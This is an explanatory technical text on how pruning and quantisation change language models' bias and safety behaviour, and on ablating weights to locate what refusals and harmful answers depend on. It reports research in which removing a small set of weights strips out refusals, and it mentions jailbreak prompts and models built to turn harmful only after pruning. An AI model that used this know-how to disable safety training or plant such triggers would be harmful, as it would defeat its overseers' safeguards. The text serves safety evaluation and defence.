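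The metric is the exponent α. Doubling λ cuts the number of eigenvalues above λ to a quarter when α is 3, but only to half when α is 2, so very large eigenvalues are more common when α is lower. Martin and Mahoney interpret a lower α, down to about 2, as a sign that the layer has learned more structure from the data. They treat values above about 6 as a sign of poor training. A developer can compute α for every layer and look for outliers, or average it over the model.

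In 2021, Martin, Mahoney and Tongsu Peng tested metrics computed from model weights on hundreds of published image and language models. Metrics based on power laws were good at ranking models within a series, such as larger and smaller versions of the same design, by reported accuracy. They also separated well-trained models from poorly trained ones, which simpler metrics based on the overall size of the weights often failed to do.

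The ranking is less dependable across architectures. In a separate analysis of models from a prediction contest, Martin and Mahoney found that metrics like α worked well among models with the same architecture and different training settings, but could do poorly across a pool of different architectures. Metrics based on the size of the weights showed the opposite pattern. α is therefore another metric for comparing closely related models, such as several fine-tuned versions of one base model.

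These studies were about general accuracy, and the eigenvalues are unlikely to reveal much more, for a mathematical reason. Rotating a layer's output, by replacing W with RW for a rotation R, leaves WᵀW and therefore α unchanged. But the next layer now receives scrambled input, and the model may produce nonsense. Two models can therefore have identical spectra and behave very differently. Other metrics tie weights to a particular behaviour, such as the share of weights that refusals depend on, but computing them requires test prompts.

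## Pruning and quantising a model for deployment

Developers usually quantise a model (store its weights less precisely) or prune it (set some weights to zero) to make it cheaper to run. Either way, the deployed model differs from the one its makers tested, and the usual accuracy and perplexity checks can miss changes in its behaviour.

### What compression saves

Developers compress models mainly to save memory. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cuts the space they need to about a quarter.

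A 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so the software divides the weights into small groups, often of 64, and picks sixteen evenly spaced values for each group. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the values can be 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Simple rounding always takes the nearest value. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, choose the stored values using calibration data, a small sample of text that the developer runs through the model.

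How much pruning saves depends on the pattern of the zeros:

- Unstructured pruning zeroes individual weights anywhere in a matrix.
- Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, attention heads or layers, which leaves smaller matrices.
- 2:4 pruning zeroes two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that recent NVIDIA GPUs can process faster.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, measured the savings on Llama-3.1-8B. Unstructured pruning, which zeroes weights in no fixed pattern, was applied to half the weights. The file stayed at 14.96 gigabytes, because it still stores every zero, and the model ran only 2% faster. 2:4 pruning, which zeroes two in every four weights, left the file the same size but made the model about 70% faster. Quantisation to 4 bits cut the file to 5.40 gigabytes. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal,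 2026) similarly found that unstructured pruning saved no storage or time on Apple hardware. Many of the studies below use unstructured pruning, so they are better evidence of how removing weights affects behaviour than of what developers are likely to ship.

### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning gives each weight the score |W| and removes the lowest-scoring ones. The score ignores the size of the input the weight multiplies. In large language models a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

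Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, correct for this with a method called Wanda. For the weight that connects input j to output i, the score is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the calibration tokens. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, and removes the same share from each output. Suppose one of these two weights has to go:

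| | Weight | Norm of its input | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Weight B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Magnitude pruning removes B, which changes the output by 0.4 (measured as a norm over the calibration tokens). Wanda removes A, which changes it by only 0.09.

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, present a method of the same name that also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each one it removes. It computes the matrix H = XXᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. Removing weight m then causes an error of

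εₘ = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

provided that the other weights change by

δ = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) · H⁻¹[:, m]

where H⁻¹[:, m] is column m of the inverse matrix. SparseGPT removes the weights with the lowest errors. To keep this affordable, it works through the matrix from left to right and adjusts only weights in columns it has not reached yet.

Sun and colleagues point out that ε is the square of the Wanda score when the inputs are unrelated. If the inputs are related, adjusting one weight can partly compensate for removing another. For example, if the inputs to A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.8, SparseGPT removes A and raises B from 0.2 to 0.236. The adjustment to B reduces the change in the output from 0.09 to 0.054.

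Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning of a 175-billion-parameter model preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity (the share of weights set to zero) and failed completely beyond 30%. Their own method, SparseGPT, reached 60% with little loss. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-2-70B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 67.1% to 60.9% with magnitude pruning, but was 67.0% with their method, Wanda, and 67.3% with SparseGPT. Smaller models lost more accuracy. The first 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda.

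The choice of calibration text affects which abilities a pruned model keeps. Both methods normally use general web text, so they may discard weights that matter only for rarer tasks. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on reasoning problems instead, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 36.9% to 55%, compared with 76.8% for the unpruned model.

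### Stable averages and changed answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that a compressed model can keep its accuracy while changing many of its answers. They used seven benchmarks to compare 16-bit chat models with copies quantised in six ways. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

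Rath and Maliakkal quote this result as 5–13.6% of answers flipping while accuracy falls by less than 2%. In the original paper, one 8-bit method caused almost no flips, so 5% is not a minimum. The count also leaves out wrong answers that changed to a different wrong answer. Including them on multiple-choice tests would raise the figures by 20–40%.

Flips in the two directions nearly cancel, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to produce one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options, which is usually narrower when the model is wrong. Quantisation adds small errors to these probabilities, which can swap the two options if the gap is narrow. In one 4-bit copy of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of wrong ones. On a test of 1,000 questions with 600 right answers, these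 rates would turn 30 right answers wrong and change 53 wrong answers. If a third of those 53 became right, the model would gain 18 right answers. Accuracy would then fall by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers had flipped.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because higher probabilities for some tokens offset lower ones for others. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance between the two models, either by counting flips or by computing the KL divergence. On MMLU the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.981. But *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that the relation between divergence and flips depends on the texts. A developer should therefore measure both on prompts from the product. A flip shows only that the model has changed, and the change may not matter to users.

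Another widely quoted figure is that up to 21% of responses flip between biased and unbiased after quantisation. It comes from *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, for which Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) quantised ten models in five ways and tested the 50 resulting models on 13 bias datasets. The 21% comes from one dataset of multi-turn conversations, where another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the final reply was harmful. On two datasets with fixed answer options, 13–14% of responses flipped. All these flips occurred where the overall bias score had not changed significantly.

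Uncertain answers were the most likely to change. In most datasets, fewer than 2% of confident responses changed, compared with 10–20% of highly uncertain ones. A developer who can read the original model's probabilities can therefore predict which answers are most likely to change.

Average results for groups of people also hid larger changes in individual models. Across all models, biased responses involving men rose by 1.6% and those involving short people fell by 1.1%. But in one 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model the figure for men rose by 18.6%, and in a copy of a larger Qwen model the figure for short people fell by 14.1%. Quantising to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods.

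### Bias after pruning

Rath and Maliakkal looked for similar hidden changes after pruning. They pruned three chat models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters at random, by magnitude and with Wanda, removing 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights. Each version answered 12,148 questions five times. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark that asks, for example, which of two people did something, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is always that the question cannot be answered, so the researchers counted how often a model chose the stereotyped answer instead. The results for Wanda were:

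| Model | Stereotyped answers, unpruned | At 50% pruning | At 70% pruning | Change in perplexity at 50% | Change in perplexity at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | +46.5% | +657% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | +3.5% | +62.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | +27.6% | +337% |

The dangerous case is Mistral at 50%, where perplexity rose by 3.5% and the share of stereotyped answers nearly doubled. A developer who checked only perplexity would probably accept that model. At 50%, the other two models had clearly worse perplexity but gave no more stereotyped answers than before. At 70%, all three gave many more stereotyped answers, but perplexity also rose sharply, which would have warned the developer.

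Rath and Maliakkal conclude that Wanda, the pruning method that best preserves perplexity, increases bias the most. They suggest that it keeps the weights needed for fluent text and discards those that help a model withhold judgement, but they did not test this explanation. At 50% pruning, only Mistral fits their conclusion. In Phi, magnitude pruning at that level raised the share of stereotyped answers to about a third, compared with 14.4% for Wanda.

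Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47–59% of previously unbiased questions became biased after 70% pruning, and they compare this with the 21% from Hua and colleagues. The two figures measure different things, because Rath and Maliakkal counted a question as newly biased if even one of the five answers was stereotyped. A model picking at random among three options would give at least one stereotyped answer on about 87% of questions (1 − (2/3)⁵). The 47–59% could therefore partly reflect a general loss of ability in heavily pruned models, and it does not show that pruning is riskier than quantisation.

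### Whether quality predicts safety after quantisation

Many developers test a quantised model's quality first and its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined this practice using 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in AWQ, GPTQ and the GGUF formats common on personal computers. The quality tests scored how coherent the outputs were and how closely they matched reference texts. The safety tests covered refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

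In nine combinations, quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models were among these nine. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.5 points higher on one quality measure and refused 68 points less often. The GGUF formats did better, with no version at about 4 bits or more among the nine, although one 4-bit version failed other safety checks.

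Each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, so no quality score could serve as a general stand-in for safety. Measurements of the models' internals were no better. For example, the direction in activation space associated with refusal was almost unchanged in every quantised copy, including those that had largely stopped refusing.

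### Whether 4-bit quantisation does more than random noise

Quantisation might change a model's refusals simply because any disturbance of that size would. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) examined this by comparing real rounding errors with artificial ones of the same size in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and measured how often the model continued it. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply.

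Quantisation to 4 bits had opposite effects on two of the models:

- Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often, 24.2% of the time instead of 18.0%, according to an AI judge. Human labels on a sample put the increase at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts instead of 45.0%. It hadn't become better at recognising harm, since it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

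The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either test.

Quantisation changes a model's original weights W to W + E, where E is the rounding error. For the two models that changed, Kaya built copies with the error shuffled within each group of 64 weights, copies with random noise of the same size, and a copy with the error reversed (W − E). The six shuffled and random copies of each model shifted its rate by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama, far less than the real error did. Reversing the error shifted both models' rates in the opposite direction from the real error, though neither shift was significant alone. Doubling or halving the real error changed the effect roughly in proportion.

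The direction of each change therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, not from a general tendency of the model to become more or less compliant when disturbed. Random errors may still be harmful, since individual shuffled and random copies of Llama shifted its rate by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, although these shifts largely cancelled in the average. Six copies are too few to show how large such shifts can get.

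The Llama copy with half the real error is more worrying for a developer. It already complied 5.8 points less often, yet the probabilities it gave to ordinary replies were almost unchanged, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change. Results also varied between quantisation methods. A popular GGUF format, Q4_K_M, did not significantly shift either model. AWQ left Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks about the same, whereas Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the same model refused 23 points fewer harmful requests. The two studies used different software and prompts, either of which could explain the difference.

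### Pruning, quantisation and distillation compared

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the original. In the versions that von Rad and colleagues tested, the smaller model starts as part of the original, for example with half the layers removed or each layer made narrower. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last four columns show scores as a percentage of the original model's.

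| Method | File size (GB) | Tokens per second | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.96 | 41,498 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wanda, 50% unstructured | 14.96 | 42,337 | 83.7 | 40.2 | 100.7 | 85.0 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 14.96 | 71,194 | 61.1 | 30.7 | 95.7 | 93.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5.40 | 38,150 | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.0 | 67.5 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.40 | 41,562 | 99.9 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 77.5 |
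| Distillation to narrower layers | 8.50 | 68,595 | 95.1 | 61.4 | 84.2 | 75.2 |

On these figures, quantisation is the best choice for most developers because it saves the most space and keeps the most ability. It took 10 to 17 minutes, while the researchers estimate that each distilled model took at least 120 hours on a large cluster. All the methods preserved multiple-choice knowledge better than reasoning, and pruned models lost the most. Developers of compression methods usually test them on knowledge questions, which may be why the methods preserve those scores so well.

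Ability and safety did not fall together. Wanda badly damaged Llama's reasoning but left its safety score intact, whereas GPTQ preserved all of Llama's knowledge but lowered its safety score by about 16%. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were also not significant, though 17 cases are too few to rule out a moderate link. Results for one model also did not carry over to another. The same Wanda pruning that left Llama's safety score intact cut Qwen-2.5-7B's score to 76.7% of its original value.

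### Compression that tries to preserve safety

Some methods try to protect safety during compression. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, propose Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning. It builds on Probe Pruning, a structured method that chooses which channels (columns of a weight matrix) to skip for each batch of prompts. The new method works as follows:

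1. Before deployment, the developer records how strongly each channel responds to general text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts.
2. When new prompts arrive, the software runs a few of their most informative tokens through the next few layers.
3. It compares the resulting activations with the records, using the KL divergence.
4. If they look more like the harmful prompts, it keeps the channels that respond most strongly to harmful prompts, because these may be involved in refusing. It fills the remaining places by the usual pruning score.

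With 30% of channels pruned, Llama-2-7B refused 57% of jailbreak-style test prompts under this method, compared with 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% under random pruning. The gains on two other models were smaller. The rate of wrongly accepted prompts, judged against the unpruned Llama model, was 25.4%, down from 31.3% with ordinary Probe Pruning. (These figures are from the paper's results table, while its text gives 21.6% and 35.3%.) The recorded prompts and the test prompts came from the same dataset, so it is unclear how well the method would recognise new kinds of attack.

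Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, change the matrix H in SparseGPT to reduce bias. Their calibration data consists of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". If X₀ and X₁ are the activations for the two sides of the pairs, the new matrix is

H = X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ + 2(X₀ − X₁)(X₀ − X₁)ᵀ

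The last term penalises any change in the difference between the layer's outputs for the two sentences. It affects both which weights are removed and how the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate. The method needs about as much compute as SparseGPT.

Proskurina and colleagues removed one weight in every four from Llama-3.1-8B, with mixed but mostly good results. On UnQover, a question set much like BBQ, the original model correctly answered in 30.1% of cases that the information was missing. SparseGPT raised this to 35.6% and the new method to 60.5%, with almost the same perplexity. On BBQ, the new method scored 70.7%, better than SparseGPT's 67.1% but below the original's 76.4%. Most other models gained much less on UnQover.

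Heavier pruning could undo the benefit. Under 2:4 pruning, Qwen-2.5-7B's UnQover score fell from 73.2% to 28.5% with SparseGPT and to 24.9% with the method meant to reduce bias. Adding 256 ordinary conversations to the calibration data raised the scores to 42.5% with SparseGPT and 47.3% with the newer method, both still far below the original. A developer can't assume that a compression method designed to reduce bias will produce a fair model.

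### Testing the compressed model

Developers need to test the exact file they will ship, because nothing in these studies reliably predicts which compressed models will behave differently. Testing only the original can also miss deliberate harm, since someone can build a model that becomes harmful only after a developer prunes it.

The best test is to run the same prompts through the original and the compressed model and count the changes in each direction. In Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama-3.2-3B, only the original complied on 54 of the 400 prompts, and only the 4-bit copy complied on 13. The difference of 41 prompts accounts for the 10.3-point drop in compliance. On 50 prompts, the same rates would give a split of about 7 to 2, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five even if quantising had no effect. A developer who tests refusals on a few dozen prompts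 could easily miss a change of this size.

Some answers will change even when the overall rate does not. In Kaya's study, the judged result changed on 3–10% of prompts in 8-bit copies, without a significant shift in the rate. An 8-bit copy is therefore a useful baseline for judging a 4-bit one. It is also safer to ship if memory allows. Developers should break down the results by user group and type of request, and repeat the test after any change to the quantisation method, its settings or the software that runs the model.

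## Pruning chosen weights to find what a behaviour depends on

Researchers can also use pruning as an experiment. They remove the weights that seem to matter most for a particular behaviour, rather than those that matter least, and look at what changes. This kind of ablation (disabling a component) resembles studying patients who have lost one ability after an injury to one part of the brain.

In an ablation, the researcher has to test both the target behaviour and abilities that should survive, such as answering trivia questions. Otherwise, if a pruned model no longer writes malware on request, the researcher cannot tell whether the pruning removed something specific to harmful requests or broke the model. The removal is informative if the target behaviour falls sharply while the other abilities do not, and if removing the same number of other weights has no such effect.

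### Estimating the effect of each weight

Removing each of 8 billion weights in turn and testing the model each time would take far too long, but gradients give an estimate of the effect of every removal at once. For a prompt and a response that shows the target behaviour, L is the negative log-likelihood of that response. If removing a weight W raises L, the response becomes less likely, so the weight was helping to produce it.

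A first-order Taylor approximation treats L as a straight line whose slope is the gradient at the weight's current value. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the change in the loss is

L(0) − L(W) ≈ −W · ∂L/∂W

A weight's signed score is W · ∂L/∂W. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1. This multiplies the probability of the response by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9. Removing a weight with a positive score makes the response more likely.

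Researchers average the scores over many examples, and the result depends on whether they keep the sign. If a weight scores −0.3 on half the examples and +0.3 on the other half, its signed average is zero, but the average of its absolute values is 0.3. Researchers can use signed averages to find weights that consistently push towards the behaviour, and absolute averages to find weights that have a large effect in either direction.

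Many weights that help to produce a harmful answer also help to produce any answer at all. To spare them, researchers score every weight twice, on examples of the target behaviour and on ordinary text. They then take a set difference:

S(p, q) = S_target(q) − S_general(p)

S_target(q) is the share q of weights that matter most for the target, and S_general(p) is the share p that matter most for ordinary text. Only weights in the first set and outside the second are removed. Here is a toy example with four weights, in which the researcher picks the two strongest for the target and protects the strongest for ordinary text:

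| | Signed score on the target behaviour | Absolute score on ordinary text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | −0.40 | 0.50 | Kept, because ordinary text needs it |
| Weight B | −0.30 | 0.01 | Removed |
| Weight C | +0.25 | 0.02 | Kept, because it works against the target |
| Weight D | −0.02 | 0.03 | Kept, because it has little effect |

A larger p protects general ability better but leaves fewer weights to remove. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the best balance on validation data.

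### Weights that refusals depend on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues studied why safety training is so easy to undo. They used set differences to look for weights in Llama 2 chat models (7 and 13 billion parameters) that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability. They used absolute scores, and tried Wanda's pruning score as an alternative to the gradient-based one.

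About 3% of the weights fitted this description. Removing them raised the models' compliance with harmful test requests from zero to over 90%, while their general ability fell only slightly. The 90% may be too high, because the researchers counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was useless. A second analysis split each weight matrix into a sum of simple components, called ranks, and found that refusals depended on about 2.5% of these.

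Wei and colleagues suggested using this sparsity as a "model-intrinsic metric" of how brittle a model's safety training is, alongside attempts to break the model with prompts. If refusals depend on very few weights, a small change to the model could remove them. With this metric, a developer could compare two open-weight models without thinking of every possible attack.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of finding weights that refusals depend on. Removing either set weakened refusals to a similar degree, but one set was about 2,600 times as large as the other. The share of weights therefore depends heavily on the search method, which is a reason to doubt that the metric is intrinsic to the model. A developer could compare models only by using the same method and settings on each. Even then,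 a small share would show only that the method had found a compact set of weights. The method might miss such a set in another model and give a larger share.

Wei and colleagues' results also show a limit on what developers can predict from the share. They froze the weights that refusals depended on and fine-tuned the rest of the model. This protected refusals against small amounts of fine-tuning but not larger ones. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, so a developer can know which weights that mechanism uses without knowing how to protect it.

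### Weights that harmful answers depend on

Orgad and colleagues mainly studied a different behaviour, namely how a model produces a harmful answer once it no longer refuses. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 chat models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using signed scores to find weights that contribute to harmful answers and absolute scores to protect weights that matter for ordinary instructions.

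The resulting sets contained only about 0.0005–0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Removing them greatly reduced harmful answers under most of the eight kinds of attack tested. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for both willingness and useful detail. For example, on harmful requests translated into nine languages with an added role-playing instruction, removing the weights lowered the average score by more than 99% in all three models.

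A pruned model might score lower only because it refuses more often. To rule this out, Orgad and colleagues also disabled the models' refusals and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Pruning still cut the score by 92–97% on validation questions, using the best settings among those that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 10 points. The pruned models often produced repetitive or meaningless text instead of a usable answer.

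The effect was weaker on a separate set of questions. Under the same combination of attacks, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, while the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14 billion parameters) and 0.46 (32 billion). These scores better estimate how well the result generalises, because the researchers did not use these questions to choose the settings. Llama also remained vulnerable to prompts that contain many invented examples of an assistant complying. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored 0.245 and the original 0.218.

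General ability fell slightly, with the largest drop in instruction-following. Llama's trivia accuracy went from 68% to 64%, and its average on a group of language and reasoning tests went from 63% to 58%.

Three controls help to show that the choice of weights mattered:

- Random weights: the researchers removed the same number of weights from each matrix, with similar magnitudes but chosen at random. Neither harmful answers nor general ability changed noticeably.
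- Next-ranked weights: they kept the top-scoring weights and removed the next group in the ranking. This reduced harmful answers too, but by less, and the gap grew under stronger attacks. In Llama the gap was modest, so the ranking has no sharp boundary between weights that matter and weights that don't.
- Factual knowledge: they used the same method to look for weights behind trivia answers. Removing these damaged trivia accuracy and harmful answers roughly in proportion, so the method does not neatly separate just any ability from the rest.

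### Shared weights and the effect of safety training

Orgad and colleagues also examined whether each kind of harm depends on its own weights. They scored weights using one kind, such as malware, then tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They excluded requests that belonged to both kinds, such as a request for malware that steals personal data when the pair was malware and privacy violations. In almost every pairing, removing the weights found with one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of the other kind. The weights found with different kinds of harm also overlapped far more with each other than with weights found using trivia questions.

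This suggests that a developer can learn something about other categories of harm by testing one. However, the weights were not concentrated in one place. In the two Qwen models, removing the selected weights from any one half of the layers did not produce the full effect. In Llama, removing them from half the layers was enough, but removing them from a quarter was not. Refusals, by contrast, depended on a short run of consecutive layers in all three models.

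Safety training appears to make harmful answers easier to separate from general ability. The clearest evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, a model whose makers published versions from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in the harmfulness score that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 5 points.

| Training stage | Reduction when the tester supplies the opening of an answer | Reduction when the tester also disables refusals |
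|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training (learning to prefer the better of two answers) | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more. From preference training onwards, pruning also damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers. The training stages came in a fixed order, so this difference could come from the amount of training rather than its type.

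Comparisons between other base models and their chat versions gave mixed results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction rose from 47.5% in the base model to 92.2% in the chat model. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was already 93.5% in the base model and rose only to 96.3% in the chat model. Orgad and colleagues point out that the Qwen base models often refused or gave warnings, presumably because their pretraining data included such answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo's mid-training version used cautious language in 45% of its answers, about as often as the Qwen base models did, but its reduction was only 46.4%.

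The results also depended on model size. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, the method could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion it did so only with a significant trade-off. It worked best at 14 and 32 billion.

### Side effects and recovery

The main side effect was over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues wrote ordinary questions about financial advice, a subject in which models also learn to refuse some requests, such as ones about insider trading. The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of the ordinary questions, up from 2.3% before pruning. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but the 14-billion-parameter one now began 73% of its replies with an apology. The pruned Llama model would be useless as a financial assistant, even though its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

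The pruned models also refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. They could still explain it when the researchers supplied the first few words of the answer, and the quality of Llama's explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5. But Llama became worse at judging which requests were harmful, calling harmless ones harmful 32% of the time, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful content and understanding it are largely separate, though their results support this better for explaining harm than for detecting it.

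Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the ability to give harmful answers, so the information was still in the model and pruning had mainly disrupted its use. The recovery was incomplete, and some answers had the format of a harmful answer but no usable content. Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset restored less of this ability. After it, the pruned Llama model scored 0.036 for harmfulness, compared with 0.300 for the unpruned one. The gap was much smaller for the largest Qwen model (0.153 against 0.224).

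The same method may help developers who fine-tune models to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as dangerous medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on bad advice, used the copy's answers to score the weights, and pruned the highest-scoring ones from the original. When they then fine-tuned the pruned original on the same kind of advice, it learned to give that advice just as readily, but its bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects. Pruning weights found with one kind of bad advice often reduced the spread from another kind too. Pruning random weights had no effect. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, which suggests that harmful answers and emergent misalignment have different causes inside the model.

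### What can be inferred from a removal

If removing a set of weights stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on at least some of them, given how the rest of the model works. Those weights may not be enough to produce the behaviour on their own. When Orgad and colleagues kept only the selected weights and set all the others to zero, the model stopped working altogether. Writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, factual knowledge and much else that the set difference deliberately excludes. The selected weights are therefore better described as a point where the behaviour is easy to break than as the place where it is stored.

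There may also be more than one such point. Orgad and colleagues report that their two sets of weights for refusals overlapped by 0.02%. If this figure is a share of the two sets combined, it is less striking than it looks, because it could not have exceeded about 0.04% even if the larger set had contained all of the smaller one.

Other parts of a model may also compensate for a removal. Suppose two attention heads can each trigger a refusal on their own. Removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer in a language model and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss, without further training. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found similar self-repair after disabling single attention heads in several families of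 models, although it was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt.

Self-repair can make the removed weights look less important than they are. It therefore casts more doubt on experiments that find no effect than on Orgad and colleagues' results, where pruning reduced harmful answers despite any compensation.

The signed score is inexact because it assumes that the loss changes linearly with the weight. Adding the term ½W² · ∂²L/∂W², which accounts for curvature, gives a better approximation. If the second derivative in the earlier example is 2, this term adds 0.25, and removing the weight raises the loss by 0.35 instead of 0.1. A weight with a gradient of zero has a score of zero, even if removing it would do great damage. The scores also treat each weight separately, so they miss pairs of weights that can replace each other. They are therefore suitable for choosing what to remove, but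 only testing the pruned model can show whether the choice was right.

### A removal that did no more than chance

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, found much less evidence that refusals depend on particular components. They studied a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless inputs, and ranked 81 components by how much each shifted the model towards or away from refusing. The components were attention blocks, MLP blocks and the projector, which links the image part of the model to the language part.

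Elluru and colleagues then pruned the 30 highest-ranked components. The model gave coherent refusals to 32.5% of 420 harmful inputs, down from 39.0% before pruning. But pruning 30 random components gave nearly the same result, an average of 32.6% over ten trials. Pruning only the projector, which had ranked first, lowered the rate to 35.8%. They conclude that no particular group of components is uniquely necessary and that refusals depend on a pathway spread over the middle layers.

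Compensation by other components could explain this result, but so could the design of the experiment:

- The researchers zeroed only half the weights in each component. If they used Wanda here, as in their other tests, it would have kept the weights that contribute most to each output, so the components may have gone on working much as before.
- Thirty components chosen at random from 81 would include about 11 of the "safety-critical" ones on average, which makes the two conditions more alike.
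- The model refused only 39% of harmful inputs to begin with, and with 420 inputs the margin of error on each figure is about 4.5 points. A moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

The result does not contradict Orgad and colleagues, because they removed individual weights completely and studied harmful answers more than refusals. It also shows why a random control is essential, since without one the fall from 39.0% to 32.5% would have looked like evidence that the ranking had found the right components.

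The same study shows why a tester should record incoherent answers separately. When Elluru and colleagues pruned half the weights of the whole model, coherent refusals of harmful inputs fell from 39.0% to 22.0%, and 22.0% of the answers no longer made sense. Compliance also fell, from 61.0% to 56.1%, which would look like an improvement on its own.

They also examined whether the components that matter in an original model still matter after compression. In two smaller vision-language models, they ranked components in the image-processing parts by their importance for answering questions about colour and size. The 25 most important components largely stayed the same after pruning or 4-bit quantisation, with an overlap of 0.72 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 25 least important changed much more, especially after quantisation, where the overlap was 0.12 to 0.16. A developer who finds what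 a behaviour depends on in the original model should therefore repeat the ablation on the compressed model.

### Pruning as a repair

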